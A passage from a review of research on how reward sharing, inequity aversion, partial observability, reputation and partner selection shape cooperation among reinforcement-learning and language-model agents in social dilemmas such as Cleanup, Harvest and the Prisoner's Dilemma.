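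The experiments used groups of five agents in two games, Cleanup and Harvest. Agents could fine one another, which took 1 reward from the agent imposing the fine and 50 from its target. In Cleanup, aversion to being ahead worked well. An agent with this aversion is penalized immediately when it eats while others go without, and the quickest way to reduce the penalty is to clean the river, which produces apples for the others. In the successful groups, two of the five agents regularly cleaned. But most of the group had to have this aversion, because agents with it are easy to exploit. Aversion to being behind did not help in Cleanup, because fining someone doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

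In Harvest, by contrast, aversion to being ahead helped only a little, because the signal changed whenever the apples' positions did. Aversion to being behind helped much more, and one such agent in a group of five was enough. Agents that over-harvest pull ahead as they do it, so the fines arrive at the right time, but the group lost a great deal of reward to fines in the process.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the inequity penalties, the benefit disappeared, so part of the improvement came from timing. With an immediate penalty, the agent doesn't have to connect an apple eaten now with a shortage hundreds of steps later. This suggests that some of the original over-harvesting was a failure of credit assignment over time, though the agents also had a real incentive to over-harvest.

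Aversion to being behind may benefit no one. In a small game with two players in separate rooms, agents with this aversion pressed a button that removed the richer player's apples, although they gained nothing from it. This behavior, which an observer would probably call spite, follows directly from the formula.

### When the agents' payoffs differ

All these games gave every agent the same reward for the same apple. If one agent earns more per apple, it can have more reward than the others without taking more than its share of the apples.

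Reward exchange also runs into difficulty here. The 2023 paper by Willis and colleagues describes a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player's payoffs are three times as large as the other's. By defecting on a cooperator, that player gains almost 3 and reduces its partner's reward by 3, so it will cooperate only if it counts both rewards about equally. Each player then has to give half of its reward to the other. The player with the larger payoffs might reasonably object, because mutual cooperation now gives each of them 6, whereas without exchange it would get 9 and its partner 3.

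In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on learning agents. In their version of Harvest, five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners fell behind, took heavy penalties and stopped moving, leaving the high earners to collect the apples. An alternative method, social value orientation, penalises an agent for the gap between its reward and the average of the others. Under this method, both groups used the beam about equally often, but the high earners spent more time out of play. Demir and colleagues infer that the low earners were aiming at the high earners, since removing one narrows the gap.

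These two results show why it is risky to infer motives from behaviour. The agents that stood still and the ones that attacked high earners were both responding to a term that the experimenters had added to promote fairness, although the first group might look lazy or generous and the second selfish.

As a remedy, Demir and colleagues propose comparing agents by how well each is doing within its own range. They rescale each running total so that the agent's lowest value so far counts as 0 and its highest as 1. They also let the weight on the fairness term differ between agents. Each agent estimates how the others are doing from the agents it can see, which pass on their own estimates of the rest. In Harvest with unequal apple rewards, this version got the low earners moving again and removed the gap in time out of play. No agent had constant access to everyone's rewards, so in this case a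 restricted view was not much of an obstacle to cooperation.

### The lazy-agent problem

Even if sharing some reward helps, sharing all of it can produce the lazy agents mentioned earlier. *Discovering Causality for Efficient Cooperation in Multi-Agent Environments* (2023) notes that such agents still receive the reward for the others' work.

*Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) found that a team reward can mislead learners. Its agents saw only four squares ahead and two to either side. In one game, Fetch, the team scored 3 points whenever an agent picked up an item and 5 whenever it delivered one. If an agent turned in a circle while its partner made a delivery out of sight, the learning rule credited the 5 points to turning in a circle. Over a long enough time, these unearned rewards may even out across the agent's actions,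 but until then they can obscure the effect of its own work.

The other problem is that once one agent has become good at a task, its partner's clumsy attempts lower the team's score, so training discourages the partner from trying. Sunehag and colleagues give the example of two footballers who share a goal tally, and the weaker one learns to stop shooting. They saw this happen even with a central learner that received both agents' observations and chose both agents' actions. They attribute both problems to partial observation, but this one would remain even if both players could see the whole pitch.

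Their remedy was to learn the team's expected reward as a sum of values, one for each agent, each based on what that agent had observed. This worked much better than independent learners or a central learner across seven tasks. But on a Fetch map with a single corridor, lazy agents still appeared unless the two agents also shared network weights.

It can be hard to tell a lazy agent from a useful specialist. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* reports experiments with two agents in Cleanup. All ten runs with a team reward, and all ten with individual rewards, ended with one agent cleaning and the other, labelled a free rider, eating. Under the team reward, however, the cleaner loses nothing by this, since it receives half the reward for every apple its partner eats. Willis and colleagues saw a similar full-time cleaner emerge after exchange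 in their seven-agent game, where it was part of a successful group. The arrangement was inefficient in the two-agent experiments, where team-reward pairs earned 0.18 per step, compared with 0.12 for pairs with individual rewards and 0.31 for pairs whose rewards combined altruism with fairness.

Agents can also become lazy when nothing is hidden from them. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) studied two language-model agents that take turns working on mathematics problems, with one planning and the other carrying out the steps. Both can read the whole exchange and learn from a single reward for the final answer. After training, the second agent often left its turn blank or copied the plan, and the pair's score on a standard test fell from 75.0 to 74.4.

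Part of the cause was a flaw in the training formula, which divided each exchange's learning signal by the number of turns. This favoured short exchanges, and exchanges with a lazy partner tend to be short. Removing the division reduced the laziness but did not eliminate it. The full fix also rewarded steps that influenced what came next, and raised the score to 78.4. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) instead estimates an agent's contribution by comparing the result with what the team would have achieved without that agent, and reports gains that vary across models and datasets.

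Partial sharing may be the simplest way to limit the problem. In Commons Harvest and Clean Up, Willis and colleagues found that groups trained at the self-interest level did better than groups trained with a full team reward. They suggest that agents which keep more of their own reward can more easily tell what their actions achieved.

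## Simple learners that cannot tell the states of the world apart

The reward-sharing experiments changed the agents' rewards but not what they could observe. Barfuss and Mann instead let each agent keep its own reward, gradually made its observations less accurate, and compared the results with those of agents that saw everything. In their social dilemma, agents that could barely tell one state from another sometimes learned to cooperate where fully informed agents defected. This is the opposite of what we would expect if poor observation simply made learners selfish.

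### Learners that take an observation for the state

These agents make no guesses about what they cannot see. Each treats its current observation as if it were the true state. It learns by the Q-learning rule given earlier, except that the reward r is multiplied by 1 − γ. This factor keeps the estimates on the same scale as the rewards, so an agent that gets 5 at every step ends up with an estimate of 5 whatever its discount factor. The agent then picks action a with probability

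X(o, a) = exp(βQ(o, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(o, b))

where the sum runs over all its actions b. The parameter β controls exploration. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random. If one of two actions is worth 0.1 more than the other, the agent picks it about 2.7 times as often at β = 10, and about 22,000 times as often at β = 100. Barfuss and Mann often report β′ = β(1 − γ) instead, so that changing the discount factor doesn't also change the amount of exploration.

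An ordinary learner updates from a limited sample of experience, so two runs from the same starting point can end differently by chance. "Deterministic learning dynamics" replace the sample with an average over everything that could have happened under the current policies, so the same starting policies always lead to the same result. Barfuss's research group compares this to an infinite replay buffer, an unlimited store of experience to learn from before each change of policy. Barfuss and Mann checked the method by running ordinary learners with large batches of experience on a small coordination task. The learners followed the predicted path closely but took about 100 times as long to compute.

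To work out the averages, one has to know which states lie behind an observation, because rewards depend on the true state s. Bayes's rule gives the probability:

B(o, s) = O(s, o) P(s) / Σ O(s′, o) P(s′)

Here O(s, o) is the chance of observing o in state s, P(s) is the share of time the world spends in s under the agents' current policies, and the sum is over all states s′. If two states are equally common and an agent misreads each 20 per cent of the time, its reading is right with probability 0.8. Researchers use this calculation to predict what the agent will learn, but the agent never does it itself.

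### A dilemma with two possible games

In each round, two agents face either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt, with equal probability and regardless of what they did before. The payoffs below come from Barfuss and Mann (2022), *Non-linear dynamics of multi-agent reinforcement learning in partially observable environments*, and the last column is the average of the two games.

| Agent's own reward | Prisoner's Dilemma | Stag Hunt | Average |
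|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Agent cooperates, partner defects | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Agent defects, partner cooperates | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The games differ only in what an agent gets by defecting on a cooperator. Each agent receives a signal indicating which game it is playing, and the signal is wrong with probability ν. At ν = 0 the agent always knows the game, and at ν = 0.5 the signal carries no information. Barfuss and Mann started from 100 random pairs of policies at each noise level, with α = 0.01, β′ = 50 and γ = 0.5. The discount factor γ makes no difference because the agents' actions don't affect which game comes next.

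With perfect signals, both agents learned to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, most starting policies led to cooperation, which gave an average reward of 2.5 over the two games. The rest led to defection and a reward of 0. When both agents' signals were slightly noisy, their average reward fell towards 2 because they kept the same policies but sometimes misread which game they were playing.

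Above a critical noise level, both agents could also learn to cooperate whatever the signal, earning 5 per round. Over a narrow range of noise, agents could end up with 0, about 2 or 5, depending on where they started. At the highest noise levels, only 0 and 5 were possible. Barfuss Lab's *Uncertain Social Dilemma*, a page of worked code, reruns the game with a different kind of learner and γ = 0.9. At ν = 0.2, learning went much as it did with perfect signals, and noise clearly mattered only at much higher levels, such as 0.45.

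### Why blurring the games can help

When the signal is uninformative, an agent has to behave the same way in both games, so its choice depends on the average column. Defecting against a cooperator gives an average reward of 4, while cooperating gives 5. The agent is still maximising its own reward. It would gain by defecting only in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can't tell when it is playing that game.

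The same reasoning applies to partly reliable signals. If the partner always cooperates and the agent reads "Prisoner's Dilemma", defecting gains the agent 1 when the reading is right and loses it 3 when the reading is wrong, which happens with probability ν. The average gain from defecting is (1 − ν) − 3ν, or 1 − 4ν. This is negative when ν is above one quarter, so neither agent then has a reason to abandon mutual cooperation.

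Reaching that outcome is harder, because if the partner still defects whenever it reads "Prisoner's Dilemma", defecting on that reading remains better for the agent too, by (1 − 2ν)². This advantage is 0.16 at ν = 0.3 but only 0.01 at ν = 0.45, where an agent with β′ = 50 would defect just 1.6 times as often as it cooperates. So exploration probably helps by gradually weakening the old policy once the signals are unreliable enough.

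The average game is still a Stag Hunt, but cooperating is the better choice only if the partner cooperates more than half the time, compared with a quarter of the time in the original. A pair that starts with little cooperation can therefore end up defecting in both games, whereas with clear signals it might have cooperated in one of them.

The result also depends on how often each game is played. If nine rounds in ten were Prisoner's Dilemmas, defecting on a cooperator would gain 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 on average, and agents that couldn't tell the games apart would defect in both. Such agents learn one action for both games, whichever is better on average. With Barfuss and Mann's payoffs and equal frequencies, that action can be cooperation, but with other payoffs or frequencies the same limitation would make the agents look more selfish.

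### When only one agent is uncertain

Barfuss and Mann also added noise to one agent's signals and left the other's clear. At low noise, only the uncertain agent lost reward. At high noise, the uncertain agent cooperated in both games, while the informed agent still defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The informed agent got 6 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 5 in the other game, an average of 5.5, and the uncertain agent got −1 and 5, an average of 2.

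The results for all the combinations, taking the cooperative outcome wherever there is one, make a new payoff table:

| Agent's average reward | Partner has clear signals | Partner has worthless signals |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent has clear signals** | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| **Agent has worthless signals** | 2 | 5 |

This is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which having clear signals corresponds to defecting. Each agent does better with clear signals whether or not its partner has them, but both do better if neither has them than if both do. Barfuss and Mann suggest that an outside authority might have to maintain this kind of uncertainty, since competing individuals are unlikely to evolve it.

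An agent that learned to cooperate under uninformative signals would gain 1 by defecting in every Prisoner's Dilemma if it could tell the states apart, and further training would then push it toward defecting. Its cooperation is as poor a guide to how it would behave in new conditions as the fully informed agent's defection is.

### Exploration, patience and the costs of a poor view

Barfuss and Mann found that, across their test environments, partially observing learners often needed to explore more and give less weight to the future than fully observing ones. The clearest case is a navigation task in which a single agent moves around a grid of 11 squares. The agent earns 1 at the goal, loses 1 at a penalty square, and can sense only whether there are walls directly to its east and west.

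An agent that could identify every square did well with γ = 0.99 and β′ = 50, but the agent with the poor view did better with γ = 0.4 and β′ = 20. The lower β′ makes its moves more random, which helps when two squares look the same but call for different moves, because an agent that always makes the same move may get stuck in one of them. The lower γ gives less weight to distant rewards, which are a poor guide for an agent that doesn't know where it is. Even at its best, the agent with the poor view earned about a tenth as much as the one with the full view. Remembering either its last action or its last observation halved the gap.

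Cooperation does not require these settings in the two-game dilemma, where the discount factor has no effect. More exploration does not always help, either. In the coordination task, a lone agent earns 1 for moving between two states and loses 1 for staying put. When its observations carried almost no information (ν = 0.49), the learner that explored less reached a slightly better policy, and reached it sooner.

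When the observations gave no information about the state, the same learner swung between choosing "left" nearly always and choosing "right" nearly always. It averaged about −1, the worst possible result. A more exploratory learner settled on random moves and averaged 0, the best possible result without memory. Barfuss and Mann attribute the cycle partly to their own method, which gives the learner infinite experience between updates, so the single reward for switching sides is negligible next to the endless penalties for staying. An agent that also remembered its last move learned to alternate within two updates and earned 1 per step, although it still couldn't see the state.

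Learning also slowed sharply near the noise level at which the outcome of the two-game dilemma changed. An experimenter who stopped training too soon near that level might mistake a half-learned policy for the final one.

In another task, a lone agent harvests a renewable resource, and a large harvest always brings more immediate reward than a small one. The experimenters merged neighbouring stock levels so that they looked the same to the agent. Most merged views lowered its reward, but a few raised it by about 1 per cent, because the agent then harvested as though it were more patient than its discount factor implied. The effect is small, but it shows that changing what an agent sees can alter its apparent restraint even when there is no other agent to consider.

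### How often ignorance helps

*The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina, Hilbe and colleagues, 2023) examines a similar question in a much larger set of games. Its simulated players remember the previous round and tend to copy players who earn more, rather than learning by reinforcement. Each game has a rich state and a poor one, and the players' choices affect which comes next. Either all players know the current state or none do.

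In one example, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 1.8 in the rich state or 1.3 in the poor one. Any defection in the rich state sends the pair to the poor state for one round. Informed players mostly cooperated, while uninformed players mostly defected. When the experimenters changed only one rule, so that the pair could leave the poor state only if at least one player cooperated, both groups cooperated often, and the uninformed group cooperated more.

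The second result was unusual. Of the 64 games with no chance in their transitions, 21 gave the same level of cooperation with and without information. Information increased cooperation in a clear majority of the others, and ignorance could increase it by a sizeable amount in only two games. Information also helped in most of the 46,656 games in a set that included chance.

Both states in these games are Prisoner's Dilemmas, and the average of two Prisoner's Dilemmas is another one. Merging the states therefore can't remove the temptation to defect, although it does in Barfuss and Mann's game. Where ignorance helped, it was because players had fewer strategies to choose from. Uninformed players settled on a rule of cooperating after rounds in which both had made the same choice, and defecting otherwise. Informed players drifted towards variants of this rule that defectors could exploit more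 easily. Barfuss and Mann's result is an exception to the simple hypothesis, but these counts suggest that hiding the state hurts cooperation more often than it helps.

### Changing environments in full view

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) reports that Q-learners cooperate most in Prisoner's Dilemmas when they retain past experience and care about the long term. This seems to conflict with the advice to put less weight on the future. The effect of that weight depends largely on whether an agent can observe the consequences of its actions.

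Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, study two learners that can each give up c to provide the other with a benefit, which is b₁ in a rich state and b₂ in a poor one. The next round is in the rich state if both cooperate and in the poor state otherwise. Both learners see the current state. If both always cooperate, a learner that defects once saves c now but receives b₂ instead of b₁ in the next round, a loss worth γ(b₁ − b₂) today. Cooperating in both states is therefore stable when γ > c/(b₁ − b₂). This threshold is one third when b₁ = 5, b₂ = 2 and c = 1.

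Mutual defection is also stable when agents rarely explore, yet simulated agents that started out defecting learned to cooperate. They did so because of sampling noise, which deterministic dynamics leave out. Value estimates fluctuate more when agents learn from smaller batches of experience, and a large enough fluctuation can move a pair out of defection. Barfuss and Mann's averaged learners lack this noise, so their results may overstate how firmly agents get stuck.

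Too little exploration can also produce cooperation that isn't in the agents' interest. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, identical Q-learners that began with high value estimates mostly cooperated when they chose at random less than about 29 per cent of the time. Defection was always the better action, but whenever both agents switched to it, their estimate of its value fell quickly. They seldom tried cooperation while defecting, so their estimate for cooperation stayed high and they switched back. More exploration corrected the estimates and ended the cooperation.

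In a harsher environment, exploration had the opposite effect. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a benefit of 5 and a cost of 1. Any defection ruins the environment, and both agents then get nothing until it recovers, with probability 0.05 per step. Again, both agents see the current state. At γ = 0.9, steady cooperation is worth 40 to each agent, while defecting once on a cooperator is worth only about 16. But if the partner is going to defect anyway, cooperating costs 1 and doesn't prevent the environment's ruin.

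With weak exploration, about half of the starting policies led to cooperation. With moderate exploration, all of them did except those that ruled out an action completely. Agents that keep trying cooperation keep the environment healthy for longer, which gives them more chance to learn the value of cooperating. With still more exploration, the agents acted too randomly to sustain cooperation.

Neither 2026 study hid the state of these environments, and hiding it would probably undo the effect of patience. Suppose the rich and poor states in the game with benefits b₁ and b₂ looked the same to a learner that treats its observation as the state. The next observation would be the same whatever the learner did, so the term γ max Q(o′, a′) in the learning rule would be the same for both actions. On average, the learned value of cooperating would then be lower than that of defecting by exactly c,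 however close γ was to 1. (Learners that update from small samples can depart from this average, as the Q-learner that played against its own past self did.) The agents would look short-sighted or selfish, but they would defect because they could not connect defecting now with a poorer state later.

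## Prisoner's Dilemmas in which partners' past behaviour is hidden

A learner can also fail to connect a defection with its consequences when those consequences come from other agents. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting hurts the defector mainly when later partners find out and refuse to cooperate. A partner's behaviour in earlier rounds may be hidden, but the world itself has no hidden state because every round is the same game.

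### How often a defection must come to light

In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, suppose all agents cooperate with anyone they do not know to be a defector. When an agent defects, its future partners find out with probability q and, if they do, always defect against it from then on.

Defecting once gains the agent 1, because it gets 4 instead of 3. If its partners find out, it gets 1 instead of 3 in every later round, since the best it can then do is defect as well. The expected loss is 2q per round from the next round onwards, which is worth 2q(γ + γ² + …), or 2qγ/(1 − γ), at the moment of choosing. Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when this loss is 1 or more, which simplifies to

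γ ≥ 1/(1 + 2q)

| Chance that partners find out (q) | Lowest γ at which cooperation is worth sustaining |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.625 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0 | none |

A patient agent can have reason to cooperate even if its defections are rarely detected. At a discount factor of γ = 0.99, detecting about one defection in 200 is enough. If defections are never detected (q = 0), the agent has no reason to cooperate, however patient it is.

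This condition ensures that a rational player gains nothing by defecting if everyone else already follows the rule. It doesn't predict what learners will do. Universal defection is also stable, at any q and γ, because a lone cooperator among defectors gets 0 instead of 1. A learner starts among partners that act more or less at random, and it can learn that defecting lowers its long-term reward only after some of them have learned to punish defectors.

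Permanent punishment also works badly for learning agents because they explore. A Q-learner that picks one of two moves at random 5 per cent of the time will defect by accident in 2.5 per cent of its games, even if its policy is to cooperate. After 100 games, about 92 per cent of such agents would have defected at least once. If partners saw every defection and never forgave one, cooperation would soon end.

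### When only the victim knows

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about a game in which one agent, the donor, can pay a cost c to give another agent, the recipient, a larger benefit b. Both then switch roles and move on to new partners, and no pair meets twice. The result applies to the case where only the recipient sees what the donor did.

For the proof, let V be the value of everything that happens to the donor from the next round on. Cooperating is worth −c + γV and defecting is worth γV. V is the same in both cases because nobody the donor will meet knows what it did. So defecting is better by c, however patient the donor is. Universal defection is therefore the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only set of strategies in which no agent would gain by changing its own strategy at any point in the game.

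The proof assumes that agents respond only to public information, so a recipient who gets nothing cannot retaliate against the next agent it meets. This assumption matters because agents that respond to private experience can sustain cooperation. Kandori (1992) had given an example in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* of a community that does so even though each agent knows only its own experience. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) describes how such "contagious" equilibria work. Everyone starts by cooperating, but an agent that meets a defector defects against its next partner, who then does the same. In a small community, the defection soon reaches the agent that started it, which gives that agent a reason not to defect first.

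The two results are compatible if the population is infinite. Players can then keep meeting new partners forever without any pair meeting twice, and the wave of defection would almost never reach the original defector. In a small group, private knowledge doesn't rule out cooperation in principle, but contagion is a fragile way to sustain it. Heller and Mohlin show that it fails once a small share of the population follows fixed strategies regardless of payoff, and they note that people in laboratory experiments don't seem to use contagious strategies.

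Gossip gives the donor a reason to cooperate. Suppose each recipient truthfully announces what the donor did, and later donors give nothing to anyone reported to have defected. A donor that always cooperates then expects −c + γb − γ²c + …, which equals (γb − c)/(1 − γ²), and one that defects expects 0. Cooperation is worthwhile when γ is at least c/b.

Zhu and colleagues tested this with eight language models. They set γ = 0.99, c = 1 and b = 5, which gave a threshold of 0.2. Nine copies of a model played 36 rounds, exactly enough for every pair to meet once. The prompt described the game as endless and instructed the model to care only about its own discounted payoff. Without gossip, six of the models never cooperated, while GPT-4o Mini cooperated 36 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8 per cent. When recipients could post public messages about donors, cooperation ranged from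 60 to 100 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode rose from 0 to 100 per cent, and in its written reasoning it compared the 1 it would save by defecting with the gifts of 5 it would lose later.

Both conditions used the same payoffs and the same instruction to be self-interested, so the difference came from whether others would learn of the model's choice. The prompt told each model which was the case, so the experiment tests whether a model can draw the right conclusion from that statement. It can't show whether training on reward would lead an agent to discover the same thing.

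When the prompt gave the game a fixed end, public knowledge was not enough to make the reasoning models cooperate. A donor has no reputation left to protect in the last round, so it should defect. Its behaviour in the second-to-last round therefore cannot affect the last, so it should defect there too, and the same logic applies to every earlier round. Three of the four reasoning models never cooperated, even with gossip, and the fourth cooperated 2 per cent of the time. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 96 per cent of the time, against its own interest.

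### Letting agents choose their partners

Learning agents can fail to cooperate even when they see their partner's past behaviour. In one set of experiments in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, 32 deep Q-learners occupied the nodes of a network and met their neighbours at random. Each agent saw its opponent's last action before choosing its own. Most runs on well-connected random networks ended in complete mutual defection. Agents with few neighbours defected less. The paper's explanation is that an agent with many neighbours seldom meets the same strategy several times in a row, which has much the same effect as lowering the discount factor γ.

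Allowing agents to choose whom they play changes the result. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) gave each agent two policies, one for choosing a partner and one for playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above. All agents could see every agent's last action, and an agent could not refuse to play when another chose it. Agents were rewarded only with their payoffs from the games, not for choosing well or being chosen often.

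With random matching, the agents quickly learned to defect and never stopped. With partner selection, they also defected at first, because they had not yet learned to choose partners and so a good record brought no benefit. They then learned to pick agents that had just cooperated, mostly to exploit them. This made retaliation worth learning, and as retaliation spread, exploiting others brought less reward. After about 15,000 episodes, most games ended in mutual cooperation. When the agents explored too little, they did not reach this point even with twice as many episodes.

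All of these agents were maximising their own reward throughout, including those that cooperated. An observer who judged their dispositions during the exploitation stage would have reached the opposite conclusion from one who judged them at the end.

Choosing partners can help even when agents know nothing about anyone's record. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (Russell, Leung and Turrini, 2026) analyses learners whose whole policy is a single probability of cooperating. If pairs always stay together or always split up, the population ends in defection. Under the "out-for-tat" rule, a pair stays together only if both cooperated in the last round, and otherwise each agent draws a new partner at random.

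Under this rule, an agent that cooperates in the first of two rounds keeps its partner if the partner cooperated too, and such a partner is more likely than average to cooperate again. With the payoffs above, this advantage is worth 3 times the variance of the cooperation probabilities in the population. If all agents cooperate equally often, the variance is zero and there is no advantage. The variance of a probability can't exceed 1/4, so over two rounds the advantage is at most 0.75, which is less than the payoff of 1 that an agent gives up by cooperating. A cooperative partner is worth more in longer episodes.

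Russell and colleagues prove that out-for-tat raises cooperation when the population is varied enough for this advantage to outweigh the drawback, though cooperation never becomes universal. The reverse rule, under which only pairs of defectors stay together, has the same effect over two rounds, because cooperating frees an agent from a bad partner. Both rules use only the pair's own last round. However, the agents follow the rule automatically, and learning whom to choose is a harder problem.

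### One observer per game

Agents in the 2019 experiments could see everyone's last action, which is a lot to assume. In *Learning to Cooperate with Minimal Observability*, Leung, Turrini and colleagues (2026) asked how little information agents need to learn to cooperate. Their agents had the same payoffs and also chose their partners, but each relied on its own memory of the last action it had seen every other agent take.

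| What agents can draw on | Games ending in mutual cooperation |
|---|---|
| Own experience, only the choosing agent updates its selection policy | below 20% |
| Own experience, both partners update their selection policies | above 40% |
| Everyone's latest action, available with probability 0.3 | about 85% |
| Own experience plus one random observer per game, both partners update | over 90% |

The first two rows differ only in how the agents learn. In the original method, an agent learned which partners to choose only from games in which it had chosen its partner. When agents also learned from games in which they had been chosen, cooperation more than doubled, although the rewards and what the agents could see stayed the same. The training method therefore caused some of the selfish-looking behaviour in the first row.

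The last row shows the Observer Model. In every round, each agent picks a partner, the pair plays one game, and a randomly chosen third agent watches and remembers what both players did. The averages come from 20 runs with 30 agents. The Observer Model also lets both partners update, so the fair comparison is with the second row. Adding the observer raises the average from a little over 40 per cent to over 90.

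Adding one observer to each game doubles the number of records. With 30 agents there are 30 games per round, in which the players make 60 records, one for each partner's action, and the observers make another 60. The observers' records are also more useful, because they often concern agents that the observer has not dealt with recently. When agents relied on their own experience, they chose an average of only 1.5 different partners per episode, compared with 4.26 in the Observer Model. Leung and colleagues suggest that agents with little information keep returning to partners they know, which goes badly when one of those partners changes its policy.

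Population size also matters, because if only victims learn about a defection, an agent in a population of 30 can defect once against each of the 29 others before they all know that it defects. In the Observer Model, cooperation fell to about 85 per cent with 50 agents and rose back above 90 per cent when a second observer watched each game.

#### How the agents came to cooperate

Each agent considers only its partner's last recorded action, which was either to cooperate or to defect. It therefore has four possible strategies: always cooperate, always defect, copy the partner's last recorded action (tit-for-tat) or do the opposite (reverse tit-for-tat). Leung and colleagues tracked how many agents followed each strategy and divided the training into four phases.

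For the first 1,000 episodes, the strategies were about equally common, and exploitation, in which one agent defects on a cooperator, was the most frequent outcome. Unconditional cooperators and tit-for-tat agents then learned to choose each other, while defectors and reverse tit-for-tat agents learned to choose unconditional cooperators and exploit them. Mutual defection became much rarer, but exploitation remained about as common as mutual cooperation for more than 11,000 episodes.

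From about episode 12,500, tit-for-tat spread and mutual cooperation rose sharply. A defector could not tell a tit-for-tat agent from an unconditional cooperator, because both had usually cooperated last time. As tit-for-tat became more common, the defector's victims were more likely to retaliate, so defecting earned less reward. After episode 17,000, over 90 per cent of games ended in mutual cooperation. Most agents now played tit-for-tat, and unconditional cooperation was the next most common strategy.

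In the version with direct experience only, exploitation overtook the other outcomes by about episode 5,000 and stayed ahead. Some agents learned to cooperate, but their numbers did not grow. Agents rarely chose tit-for-tat players as partners in this version. In the Observer Model, agents often chose them, and tit-for-tat players could earn enough for the strategy to spread.

The timing depended on how often the agents chose at random, which was 1 per cent of the time for the standard agents. At half that rate, mutual cooperation began to rise at about episode 25,000 instead of 12,500. At 5 per cent, agents learned faster, but mutual cooperation stayed below 80 per cent because more agents became unconditional cooperators, leaving fewer to resist defectors.

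### When knowing a partner's identity reduces cooperation

A little information about partners helps, but the partner-selection experiments in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* show that more does not always help further. Any of the 32 agents could choose any other as a partner, and the records of their past actions were public. The experimenters varied whether a record covered the last one, five or ten actions, and whether an agent also received its partner's identity, a number that always belonged to the same agent. They ran each of the six combinations 20 times, for 200,000 rounds each time.

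Without identities, mutual cooperation became common whatever the length of the record. With identities and a record of one action, it rose to about 40 per cent early on, then fell to below 30 per cent on average by the end. With identities and a record of five or ten actions, it ended above 50 per cent, not clearly different from the results without identities.

An agent that knows who its partner is can learn a separate response to each individual, so it can defect on unconditional cooperators while avoiding agents that retaliate. Seeing a single past action doesn't allow this, because both kinds of partner will usually have just cooperated. Revealing identities therefore removed the uncertainty that had protected unconditional cooperators in the Observer Model.

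The paper also points out that cooperators have more to learn than defectors. Few agents choose a defector as a partner, so a defector mostly plays the agent it has picked and only has to learn to exploit that one. Many agents choose a cooperator, so it meets several exploiters, and if it responds to each individual separately, it has to learn to retaliate against every one of them. Without identities, it can learn a single rule for all of them, which is to defect against anyone whose last action was a defection. Longer records probably restored cooperation because they were a better guide than identity, so agents again learned general rules.

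If slower learning were the whole explanation, cooperation would probably recover eventually. Cooperation was still falling slowly at the end of training, which suggests that exploitation had become self-sustaining, although 200,000 rounds may have been too few to show a recovery. Identity also makes the input larger, and the network has to learn what the extra digits mean. Giving agents meaningless digits, reshuffled every round, would show how much of the decline came from this.

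This result is easier to reconcile with the Observer Model than it first appears. Leung and colleagues' agents could use identities when choosing partners, because each potential partner had its own place in the input. When playing, however, they saw only the partner's last recorded action. They could therefore seek out a particular agent but could not learn to play differently with it based on its identity. It is an open question whether cooperation in the Observer Model would survive if the playing policy also received identities.

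### Why the kind of information matters

These experiments show that the kind of information agents have about their partners matters as well as the amount. A second-hand report of one action increased cooperation, while an accurate label for the partner reduced it. Longer records raised cooperation when agents knew their partners' identities, but delayed it when they didn't, so that mutual cooperation peaked at about 100,000 rounds instead of 50,000. In a longer record, an agent that retaliates shows some defections while an unconditional cooperator shows almost none, so defectors could again tell which agents were safe to exploit.

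The same feature of the record disadvantages agents that punish. Anastassacos and colleagues found that when a tit-for-tat agent defects against a defector, its last visible action becomes a defection, and others are then less likely to choose it. Unconditional cooperators avoid this problem, and for a while they earned the most, partly because tit-for-tat agents restrained the defectors.

One remedy would be to show whom the punisher was facing. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways to get language models to cooperate, calls this higher-order information and notes that researchers disagree about whether a reputation should include it. In theory, this information helps to identify agents that free-ride on others' punishing, but simpler rules fit people's behaviour better.

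Heller and Mohlin show that a fuller record can also be worse than a partial one. They study patient, rational players who each see a few of their partner's past games, in a population where a small share of players follow fixed strategies. If the payoff for exploiting a cooperator rises from 4 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Cooperation then cannot last if players see only what their partner did. A player who sees past defections expects another and so has less to gain from defecting, which means that a record of defections, if anything, protects the defector from exploitation.

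If players see what both sides did in each past game, cooperation is stable only if the gain from defecting on a cooperator is less than half of what the cooperator loses. Here the gain is 2 and the loss is 3, so this record isn't enough. With the original payoffs the gain is 1, and it would be. A record that shows how the partner treated cooperators but leaves out what it did to defectors works in every Prisoner's Dilemma, because players can then punish defectors without damaging their own reputation.

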